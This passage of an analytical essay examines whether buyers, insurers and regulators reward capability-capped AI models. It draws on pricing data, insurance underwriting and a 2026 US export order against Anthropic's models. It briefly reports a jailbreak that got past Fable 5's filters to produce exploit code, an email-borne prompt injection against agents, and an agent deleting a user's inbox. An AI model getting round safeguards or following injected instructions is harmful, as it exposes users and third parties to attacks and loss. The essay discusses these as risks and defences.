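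OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they can switch models by changing a line in their software. The research firm YipitData found that the average price paid on OpenRouter fell by about 15% in the first three months of 2026 as developers moved to cheaper models, while large companies buying through cloud services continued to prefer frontier models. A Menlo Ventures survey of 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025 put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic.

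Businesses adopt new flagship models quickly, but not at any price. Willison reports figures from Ramp, a business credit card company, based on the bills of 70,000 firms. In July 2026, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of their spending on Anthropic's models and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3%, with Fable behind both. Opus 4.8 came out after April's Opus 4.7, so it took the lead within a few months. Willison thinks the figures support the idea that Fable's cost limited its adoption, though Fable had only returned to the market that month. Customers who deliberately chose Opus 4.8 over Fable may have wanted a lower price or fewer interruptions rather than more safety.

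Prices per token can overstate what a customer saves by choosing a weaker model, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a task in Artificial Analysis's general test cost an average of $2.03 with Opus 5 and $2.75 with Fable 5. Opus 5 was half the price per token but only 26% cheaper per task. The saving was larger on a programming test run by the software company Cursor, where Opus 5 cost $8.23 per task, compared with $17.32 for Fable 5, and scored nearly the same.

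Opus 5 was also less restricted than Fable 5 in biology and chemistry. Anthropic considered it less dangerous in those subjects, so questions about them did not fall back to another model. A biologist who switched to Opus 5 got a cheaper model with fewer limits. Some customers may therefore buy a weaker model to avoid limits, and sales figures don't distinguish them from customers who are willing to accept limits.

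### What people would pay

Experiments can separate motives that sales figures mix together. The most useful is *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), which asked people to choose between AI subscriptions with randomly varied features and prices. Its model scores each plan by adding a weight for each feature, a weight for the price and a random element, and assumes that people pick the plan with the highest score. Dividing a feature's weight by the price's weight gives the feature's value in dollars.

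Participants would pay $11.20 a month to stop people at the company from reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. Price was still the main reason for 38% of choices.

Under that model, the three amounts add up to $20.63 a month, more than the $20 that a basic Claude subscription costs. Few subscribers seem likely to double their bill. Participants in an experiment don't pay for what they choose, so the order of the amounts is probably more reliable than their size.

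People disliked human review most, but a company that wants to catch misuse may need staff to read suspicious conversations. If it does, customers would pay to avoid that safeguard.

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. On average, they bid close to what economic theory recommends, and those who used the AI's personalised service bid more than theory predicted. According to the study, real labels can seldom offer such a complete guarantee. A cap on a model's capabilities has the same weakness, since a developer can rarely promise that nobody will get around it.

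Trust in AI seems to have more effect on whether people will pay for it than on how much they will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked participants what they would pay for AI agents to take over various tasks. The median was $8.99 a month for work, $5 for subjects such as health and personal finance, and $2 for emotional support. Greater trust in AI multiplied the odds of being willing to pay anything each month by 1.52, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Among those willing to pay, trust made no significant difference to the amount.

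If that pattern holds for caps, a seller known for restraint would win more customers but couldn't charge them more. The extra customers could still be worth a lot. For a company that earns $20 a month from each subscriber, gaining a fifth more subscribers adds as much revenue as raising the price to $24 without losing any. But the participants who most wanted AI to do things for them were also more willing to pay, which gives sellers a reason to add abilities rather than remove them.

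Survey results are more encouraging, but the companies that commission them often have something to sell. In a survey commissioned by the privacy software company Usercentrics, 52% of consumers said they would pay more, by an average of 7%, for brands that are open about how they use AI with personal data, according to Bernama's *Usercentrics*. In Germany, the figures were 73% and 9%.

People don't always act on such opinions. F-Secure (2026), a security company that surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain, observes that people may distrust AI in principle and still accept a convincing answer because checking it would take too long. In a more careful experiment with 1,989 Americans, *Demand for Conversational AI*, by Ash, Capozza and Galletta, found that privacy affected which assistants people wanted, but that making an assistant free raised interest sharply.

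The surveys mostly cover consumers and the sales data mostly cover software developers and businesses, so together they don't quite support the conclusion that people claim to value safety and then buy whatever is cheapest. They also measure different things. Privacy and freedom from advertising benefit the person paying, and none of these studies measured what anyone would give up to make a hospital used by strangers harder to hack.

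Even a real safety premium of 7% would be hard to find in sales data because the price difference between model tiers is much larger. On Fable 5.2, the premium would be $2.80 per million output tokens, while moving down one tier to Opus 5.5 saves $20.

### Models sold as unrestricted

Some sellers advertise their models' lack of limits. Elon Musk's company xAI launched the chatbot Grok in 2023 with a promise that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. That same year, a seller on hacking forums charged a subscription for WormGPT, a chatbot meant for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software. Venice, another subscription service, sells access to models that it describes as private and uncensored.

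Hobbyists also take open-weight models, train them not to refuse, and give them away. Free downloads show interest but not what anyone would pay, and criminals don't publish their sales, so the size of this market is largely guesswork.

Customers do give something up for these products. The strongest models come with filters, so a buyer who insists on an unrestricted one usually has to accept a model some way behind the best. That is a trade of general ability for freedom from restrictions, the opposite of the trade that a seller of caps hopes for. (Most of these products remove refusals rather than caps.)

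Some of the demand is for serious, lawful work. The clearest sign is probably the price of GPT-6 Cyber, since OpenAI evidently expects approved defenders to pay twice the price of its ordinary model for the skills they need.

### Telling a safety premium from a saving

Customers might choose a capped model because it is cheaper or because they value the cap. To find out which, a seller would have to see whether they still choose it when they can buy the uncapped version at the same price and know the difference.

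Anthropic may already have customers who choose a capped model without getting a discount. Suppose a hospital group has approval to use Mythos 5.2 for its security team and could use it elsewhere, but gives its billing department Fable 5.2 at the same price. If it kept doing so after Anthropic made Mythos 5% cheaper, the cap would be worth at least 5% to it. The group's choice would not show demand for the cap if Anthropic's terms allowed Mythos only for security work, because the billing department could not have used Mythos anyway.

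Google has come close to running this experiment by accident. Through November 2026, Google Cloud gave customers half their spending on Gemini 4 Argon back as credits, but excluded Argon Cyber Permissive, which therefore cost twice as much. On 1 December the discount ended and the prices became equal. Approved customers who had used ordinary Argon only to save money can now be expected to switch to the permissive version if they have any use for it. Some will stay because nobody has changed the settings, so the choices of customers who arrive after 1 December are better evidence, but only Google has those figures.

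Such a test would still not show whom the buyer wants to protect. The hospital may choose Fable for its billing department because it fears an intruder could turn the department's AI agent against the hospital's network. Researchers could find out with an experiment like the one with the subscriptions, offering plans that differ only in their caps. One cap would stop the AI from deleting the customer's files, and the other would stop it from helping to design a virus. The price people put on the second cap would be a much better measure of demand for the caps that AI companies sold in 2026.

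## Whether insurers charge less for limited AI

As of late 2026, no AI insurer seems to advertise a discount for companies that use or sell a capped model. Insurers could have a reason to offer one even if customers won't pay for caps, because an insurer that has to pay a hospital's claim cares whether AI helped somebody break in, while the company whose AI was used may not. Insurers that sell AI cover mostly look at how reliable a system is and how well its owner controls it, and many ordinary insurers have been trying not to cover AI at all.

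### What a discount would have to be worth

To set a premium, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size, and adds a loading for expenses, capital and profit. Suppose a firm's AI agents have a 3% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $30,000 a year. If the loading is 40% of the premium, the insurer divides $30,000 by 0.6 and charges $50,000.

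Suppose also that the agents' work is worth $500,000 a year to the firm. A cap that halved the chance of a claim would cut the premium from $50,000 to $25,000. That saving would cover the firm's loss if the cap reduced the value of the agents' work by no more than 5%. If the cap reduced it by 10%, the firm would break even only if the insurance were free.

Real discounts are usually smaller than half. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for clients with excellent security, and that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering inspections. In the example, a 25% discount is $12,500, enough to offset a cap that reduces the agents' work by 2.5%. Fable 5.1's filters lower its Terminal-Bench score by about a twelfth. If a firm lost a twelfth of its agents' output, a 25% discount would offset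 the loss only if the premium were at least a third of the value of their full output.

A law firm that never asks AI for hacking help would need hardly any discount to accept a cap on the AI's hacking ability. But the insurer may be able to offer only a small discount, because the premium reflects harm to strangers only to the extent that courts make the policyholder pay for it.

The insurer must also be able to measure the cap, check that it stays in place and show that it reduces claims. Outsiders can't easily measure a trained-in cap, and a customer can loosen an agent's permissions the day after an inspection. A yearly policy can outlast the cap, since the trained-in part of Anthropic's cyber cap lasted only about two months.

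There is little evidence on insurance claims involving AI. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that only use AI rarely appear. According to a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. A model that can't hack can still infringe copyright, so these cases give insurers no reason to charge less for a model because its hacking ability is limited.

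### Ordinary insurers' exclusions

For years, most companies had some cover for AI losses by default, because their liability policies didn't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Trout and colleagues put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category as of March 2026. Insurers can't offer a discount for limited AI if they have never priced the risk of AI.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to a company's products and completed work. The insurer W. R. Berkley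 wrote an "absolute" exclusion for policies covering directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. It applies even when a policyholder fails to notice that somebody else's content came from an AI.

These exclusions treat capped and uncapped models alike, so a firm that picks a weaker model out of caution gets no extra cover. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content. Both Anthropic's small Haiku models and Mythos fit that definition.

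It is unclear how many insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients hadn't checked for them. Some insurers may charge extra for AI instead of excluding it. That would be better for sellers of caps, because an insurer that charges for AI has to decide which systems get a lower price.

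### What AI insurers rate

Insurers in a small specialist market already make such decisions. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI models since 2018 under the name aiSure. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that any type of model can be insured and that the premium depends on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. The company studies how a model was built and uses the model's past results to estimate how often it will underperform.

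With the insurer Mosaic, Munich Re also offers AI developers cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. The policy pays when the model misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, said in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) that his team looks at the model, what it does and how people use its outputs, rather than at the customer's industry.

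A cap could make this kind of cover more expensive. Suppose a software company guarantees that its AI will find 95% of the faults in a customer's code. If a cyber filter blocks some of the code, the AI will miss the target more often and the premium should rise. Mosaic told The Royal Gazette that it sets the threshold separately for each risk, so the company could promise 85% instead. The premium depends on how the AI performs relative to the guarantee, so a weaker model can cost as little to insure as a stronger one if the company promises less.

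Armilla, which writes policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, covers more kinds of harm, including false statements, leaked data and agents' mistakes. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* gives limits of $25 million per customer and $5 million per model, with prices based on a technical review of each system. Its *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* adds that terms and prices take account of performance, controls and governance. A limit on what an agent may do could well count as a control, but Armilla gives no figure for its effect on price.

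The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that systems passing the audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers do for airbags and anti-lock brakes. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard calls for safeguards that stop agents from exceeding their intended scope and authorised privileges.

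That rule keeps an agent within the scope its owner has chosen, however wide. An agent authorised to move millions of dollars can satisfy it just as well as one that can only read invoices. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that make the underlying models, so it gives Anthropic no direct credit for Fable's filters.

None of these companies advertises a lower premium for a less capable model or publishes a discount based on a system's autonomy or permissions. Their underwriters may still consider these factors privately, since they assess systems one at a time.

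### Autonomy and permissions

Limits on autonomy and permissions seem the most likely to earn a discount. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask whether a system recommends actions or carries them out, how much people oversee it and what it can access, and set premiums accordingly. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, lists permissions among three things that insurers are watching in AI agents, according to the Insurance Business article *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*.

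The actuary James Li describes an accident in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Letting the agent read messages but not delete them would have prevented the loss, and an insurer could have checked that setting without understanding the model.

Trout and colleagues also mention a "rule of two", under which an agent may do at most two of three things: process material from untrusted sources, see private data, and communicate with outsiders or make important changes. An agent that can do all three might read a malicious email and follow its instructions to send out the company's secrets. Removing any one ability prevents this attack. The rule is a real capability cap, since it makes the agent less useful, and it is specific enough to write into an insurance policy.

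Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a startup in San Francisco, raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that does the blocking itself doesn't have to trust the customer to keep the limit switched on. Harbor would be selling a limit and the insurance reward for using it as one product, which is closer to a market for weaker AI than anything the established insurers offer. But companies already want limits that protect their own inboxes and secrets, so the reward would only strengthen an existing motive.

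### The comparison with cars

Kvist's airbags and brakes are a slightly awkward comparison for caps, because they don't take away anything a driver wants. Still, insurers' work on car safety has had measurable results. Manufacturers have improved their designs in response to crash ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, and they didn't have to make cars slower to get better ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes prompted by the ratings.

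Telematics is closer to a cap. A device in the car records how the customer drives, and the insurer can charge careful drivers less. This rewards drivers for not using the car's full power, without making the car less powerful. Trout and colleagues want something similar for AI. Model developers would tell insurers how much a customer uses a model, which version it runs, whether content filters are on and how often they block requests. An insurer could then see whether a customer was using Fable or Mythos, and could base the price on what the customer's agents did. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) develops a method for pricing based on agents' behaviour, using records of that behaviour to estimate losses. But customers who pay 10% extra to keep their data in one region may not want to show an insurer their logs.

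In 2019, after announcing a top speed for its cars, Volvo introduced the Care Key, which lets owners set a lower limit before lending a car to someone. The company said it was inviting insurers in several countries to discuss favourable terms for drivers using these features. Just Auto reported that Volvo expected to announce the first of several agreements soon.

It is unclear whether any insurer charged less because of the speed limits, and Volvo mentioned no discount in its announcement. To price a discount, an insurer would have needed to know how many claims came from Volvos travelling faster than the new maximum, and there may have been few. The Care Key could affect more journeys, but owners choose when to use it, so an insurer would have had to check the settings. AI insurers likewise have to check which permissions customers give their AI systems.

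### Insurers as private regulators

Discounts are only one way for insurers to influence safety. They can also refuse to cover careless companies, inspect the ones they do cover and pay for research. In 1894, American insurers who were worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories to test equipment, and its mark became an informal condition of getting insurance. Building codes later required certified equipment. If AI insurers made a cap a condition of cover in the same way, companies that needed insurance would have to accept it even without a discount.

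Trout describes a long dispute over how well this works. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers do much of a regulator's job, because they have to assess how harm happens and decide which precautions are worthwhile. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often fail at it. They underprice risks to win customers, don't coordinate, and sometimes encourage clients to meet requirements on paper or hide information rather than become safer. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning a company takes less care when someone else will pay for the damage.

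Moral hazard is a serious obstacle to using insurance to create demand for weaker AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI for fear of errors, and they want insurance to give such companies the confidence to use more AI. In another survey they cite, over two-thirds of business leaders were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated AI cover. A company with this cover may then choose a more autonomous agent because it has less need for a limit.

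Anaesthesia is probably the best precedent for Ben-Shahar and Logue's side. Insurers and American anaesthetists pooled their records of malpractice claims and worked out safer practices, and insurers took 15% to 25% off the premiums of doctors who adopted them. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, although the insurance project was not the only cause. The doctors kept practising but did so more safely, and the nearest equivalent for AI is better testing and monitoring, which needn't make a model weaker.

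Cyber insurance gives weaker support. In a survey of German businesses, insured companies' cyber losses grew by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy grew by 250%. Insurers may have made their clients safer, or they may have chosen clients who were already safer. Insurance can also encourage crime, since criminals may demand a ransom because the victim is insured. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that most scholars doubt cyber insurers improve security, but they think disciplined insurers reduce losses. Trout and two of those colleagues work for AIUC, which would benefit if insurers adopted its standard.

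### Losses that arrive together

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms like the one in the first example, each with a 3% chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $30 million a year and will rarely pay more than about $46 million. It needs about $16 million in reserve to cover the difference. If its investors want 8% a year on that money, the reserve adds about $1,300 to the price of each policy.

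If every firm uses the same AI model, so that a single fault would hit them all, the expected cost is still $30 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once in 33 years. It needs $970 million in reserve, which adds about $78,000 to each policy. The cost per policy before expenses rises from roughly $31,000 to $108,000, although no firm is more likely to make a claim.

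This worry is realistic because three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which one badly adjusted AI inspector passes a whole run of defective products and causes thousands of identical claims.

Correlation also changes which caps should get the largest discount. In the example, halving the chance of the shared fault reduces the cost of a policy by only about 13%, because the insurer must still be able to pay the full $1 billion, while halving the damage each firm can suffer reduces it by 50%. A limit on how much an agent can spend or delete should therefore get a larger discount than a filter that only makes an accident less likely.

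Insurers can avoid the cost more simply by excluding shared failures. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that come from defects in the underlying model, at least for now. Under such a policy, a safer underlying model would save the insurer nothing, so the insurer would have no reason to charge less for it.

The same problem is worse for caps on hacking and biology. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse, and that private insurers will offer almost no cover for disasters costing more than $50 billion, such as a biological attack planned with AI. Fable's filters are meant to prevent these losses, but an insurer that doesn't cover them gains nothing from the filters.

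It is possible to price rare disasters. Trout and colleagues say nuclear insurers were pricing their risks with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very little data. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, backed by an insurer they jointly owned. Plants that did better in inspections paid lower premiums, and serious incidents became much rarer.

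Trout proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance for the largest AI developers and thinks it could work in a similar way. He wants them to share one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual they own jointly, and would not let any of them rely solely on its own insurer. If one member's model helped cause a disaster, the others would share the bill, so they would have good reason to charge a member less for having an effective biology filter and to check that the filter worked.

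## Whether regulators reward limited products

Regulators can reward a weaker product more directly than insurers, by exempting it from rules that apply to stronger ones. They already do this for several kinds of vehicle, and people buy the weaker versions in large numbers. AI laws contain almost no such exemptions. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 even though it had the safeguards meant to make it safe to sell.

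### Bicycles, motorcycles and drones

In the European Union, an electric bicycle counts as an ordinary bicycle if its motor is rated at no more than 250 watts, helps only while the rider pedals, and cuts out at 25 km/h. A speed pedelec, which assists up to 45 km/h, counts as a moped. In Germany, its rider needs a licence, an insurance plate and a helmet, and must stay off most cycle paths.

Germans bought about 2.1 million electric bicycles in 2023, according to the industry association ZIV, and speed pedelecs make up well under 1% of the market. In Switzerland, where speed pedelecs may use cycle paths, their share has been closer to a tenth. Speed pedelecs also cost more, so the law does not explain the whole difference, but buyers seem to care a lot about where they can ride.

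Some buyers then remove the limit. Cheap tuning kits make the motor's speed sensor report a lower speed, so the motor keeps helping beyond 25 km/h. Bosch, a large maker of these motors, added software to its 2020 models that detects tuning and cuts the assistance. French law allows up to a year in prison and a fine of €30,000 for tuning a bike. Nobody has a reliable count of tuned bikes, but Bosch's decision to add detection suggests there are more than a few.

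The EU's A2 motorcycle licence, usually available from age 18, covers motorcycles of up to 35 kW. After two years, the rider can take a further test or course to ride a motorcycle of any power. Honda built its CB500 range to produce exactly 35 kW. Other manufacturers restrict a stronger motorcycle to 35 kW, which is legal only if the original produces no more than 70 kW. Kawasaki therefore made a 70 kW version of its 92 kW Z900 that dealers could legally restrict to 35 kW.

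Registration statistics usually sort motorcycles by engine size rather than licence class, so the market share of restricted motorcycles is hard to establish. The restriction is meant to be temporary. A dealer can restore full power once the owner has a full licence, though some riders remove the limit earlier. These buyers will pay for a weaker motorcycle while the law bars them from riding a stronger one, but they don't prefer it.

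Small drones are the clearest case of products designed to stay under a legal limit. In the United States, people who fly for fun don't have to register a drone that weighs less than 250 grams. In the EU, they can fly one without taking a test, though they must register as operators if it has a camera. In 2019 the Chinese company DJI launched the Mavic Mini, which weighed 249 grams. Japan's limit was then 200 grams, so DJI sold a 199-gram version there with a smaller battery, which cut the flight time from 30 minutes to 18. Japan lowered its limit to 100 grams in 2022, so the 199-gram version was no longer exempt.

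DJI has kept making drones just under the 250-gram limit. Its Mini 5 Pro has a listed weight of 249.9 grams, with a tolerance of 4 grams either way. Official registers don't show how well these drones sell, because they leave out drones that are exempt from registration. Owners can exceed the limit by fitting a bigger battery. DJI's extended battery for the Mini 3 Pro raised the flight time from 34 minutes to 47 and took the drone over 250 grams, and DJI did not sell that battery in Europe.

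The American 250-gram threshold came from an estimate of harm to bystanders. In 2015, a government task force calculated that a drone of that weight would fall at about 25 metres per second, with an energy of 78 joules (½ × 0.25 × 25²). The task force assumed that an 80-joule blow to the head has a 30% chance of killing someone.

In all three cases, the legal test depends on something that the limit changes and that anybody with a scale or a test bench can measure. The buyer also gets the reward immediately, by avoiding a test, a plate or a wait of several years. A slower bicycle mostly protects other people, but the exemption gives its rider a selfish reason to choose it. Buyers of Fable 5.2 get a similar reward only from Anthropic, by avoiding the vetting it requires for Mythos 5.2. That vetting works like a licence issued by the seller.

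### Versions for children and teenagers

Laws and lawsuits have helped create a separate tier of AI products for minors. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the company must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

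Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after families sued over teenagers' deaths. OpenAI lets parents switch off voice conversations, image generation and ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats on a teenager's account. These restrictions are capability caps because the teenager gets a product that does less. Rules on sexual content are closer to refusal policies.

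Unlike the exemption for slow bicycles, this tier doesn't reduce the seller's duties. SB 243 adds duties when the user is a minor, so a company can avoid them by excluding minors. Some parents may prefer the limited version, and a school might buy only that, but ChatGPT's teenage users don't pay less for it. Many would presumably prefer the adult version, and the simplest way to get it is to lie about their age. OpenAI estimates ages from how people use ChatGPT, and sometimes mistakes an adult for a teenager.

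### What AI laws measure

The main laws on frontier models set their thresholds by training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some also use the developer's revenue.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the European Commission | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
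| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million for the full set of duties | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, as in California | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

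The EU presumes that a model above its training-compute threshold poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can designate other models too, according to the guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The provider of such a model has to evaluate it, test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (Insurance Journal, 2025). A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps to identify general-purpose models, which have lighter duties such as documentation. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this amount of compute is typical for training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset.

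Capping a finished model doesn't reduce the computation counted for its training. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running the model, because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to correct the weights. A model that uses 49 billion weights per token, like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens, and adding a filter afterwards wouldn't lower that total.

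Building the cap into the model could push a developer over the EU's computing threshold. The method that Shilov and colleagues tested, which confines unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the network, took about 6% more computing. At that rate, a model that would have needed 9.6 × 10^24 operations would need about 10.2 × 10^24, and the safety measure would subject the developer to the EU's extra duties. Filtering the training text can reduce the total if the developer doesn't replace what it removes, but removing the same amount of harmless text would reduce it just as much.

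The AI Act lets a provider argue, in exceptional cases, that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk. The test is whether the model's abilities match those of the most advanced models, so a product like Fable 5, which led nearly all of Anthropic's benchmarks with its filters on, would be a poor candidate for the exemption. A model limited in all its abilities would have a better chance, but its developer could probably have saved money by training a smaller one.

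The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply, comes closer to rewarding a cap. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers may not have to publish summaries of their safety work for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes a related exemption from outside evaluation for developers who show, partly by comparing benchmark results, that their model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code.

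A company that had already paid to put its uncapped model through the full process might use these exemptions to save some evaluation and paperwork costs on a capped version. An unmodified copy with the same abilities could also qualify, so the exemptions mainly reward similarity to a model that evaluators have already checked.

The EU rules also give little weight to removing a cap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider, with their own duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Proud and Fram restored much of a deleted skill with a handful of examples, which takes far less computing than that, so someone who retrains an open-weight model this way to undo its cap does not become its provider. The law is stricter about electric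 bicycles and treats one that its rider has tuned as an unapproved moped.

There is no good public evidence that AI developers keep models just under a compute line, as DJI keeps drones just under a weight line. It would be hard to detect. Anyone can check a drone's weight, but outsiders usually have to estimate training compute from a model's size and the length of its training, and developers often keep both secret. Even a developer known to have stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations might have run out of chips or money rather than chosen to stay under a line. The leading companies cannot realistically keep their best models under these lines.

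The revenue thresholds are even less useful to a company that wants credit for a cap. Anthropic and OpenAI each earn many times $500 million a year and could fall below that threshold only by giving up most of their customers. In California, any developer above 10^26 operations has some duties, but a startup that earned $400 million from an uncapped frontier model would have fewer than Anthropic has when it sells a capped one. Exempting small companies reduces their paperwork, but liability also deters them least.

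### The export order of 12 June

In June 2026, the US government had to decide how to treat an actual capped product. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing the newly released Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

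The next day, a Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm and required a licence before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) includes a log from a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. The replies stopped at 9:59 pm, when the script received an error message saying to use Opus 4.8.

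Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). His letter relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Other experts doubted that the law applied, since Anthropic's customers use the models remotely and never receive a copy. Just Security noted that the government did not publish the order or its legal basis.

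Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

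Anthropic's later tests strengthened the technical objection. Amazon's technique had once led Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, Amazon had not found a hacking ability unique to Fable 5.

Officials had reasons to worry beyond the finding. They maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous abilities, and the model behind Fable's filters was the same one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general sale. Even if Amazon's technique was harmless, it would be reasonable to ask how long the filters would last against a foreign intelligence service, which would have more time and skill than most people who try to trick a chatbot.

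The administration had also lost trust in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had shown the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable was released, and the government had been in open conflict with Anthropic over the Pentagon contract since February. These disputes make it hard to know how much Fable's safeguards mattered to the decision. Reuters' source close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

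Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order in Congress in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

### The price of readmission

The order applied to both versions of the model, although only Fable 5 had the strong safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), the government disagreed that Fable was a safer model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the uncapped version, to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 had to wait until 1 July. The government evidently trusted a short list of known users more than safeguards that had to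 work against everyone.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after a new evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming, so the product customers got back was more restricted than before.

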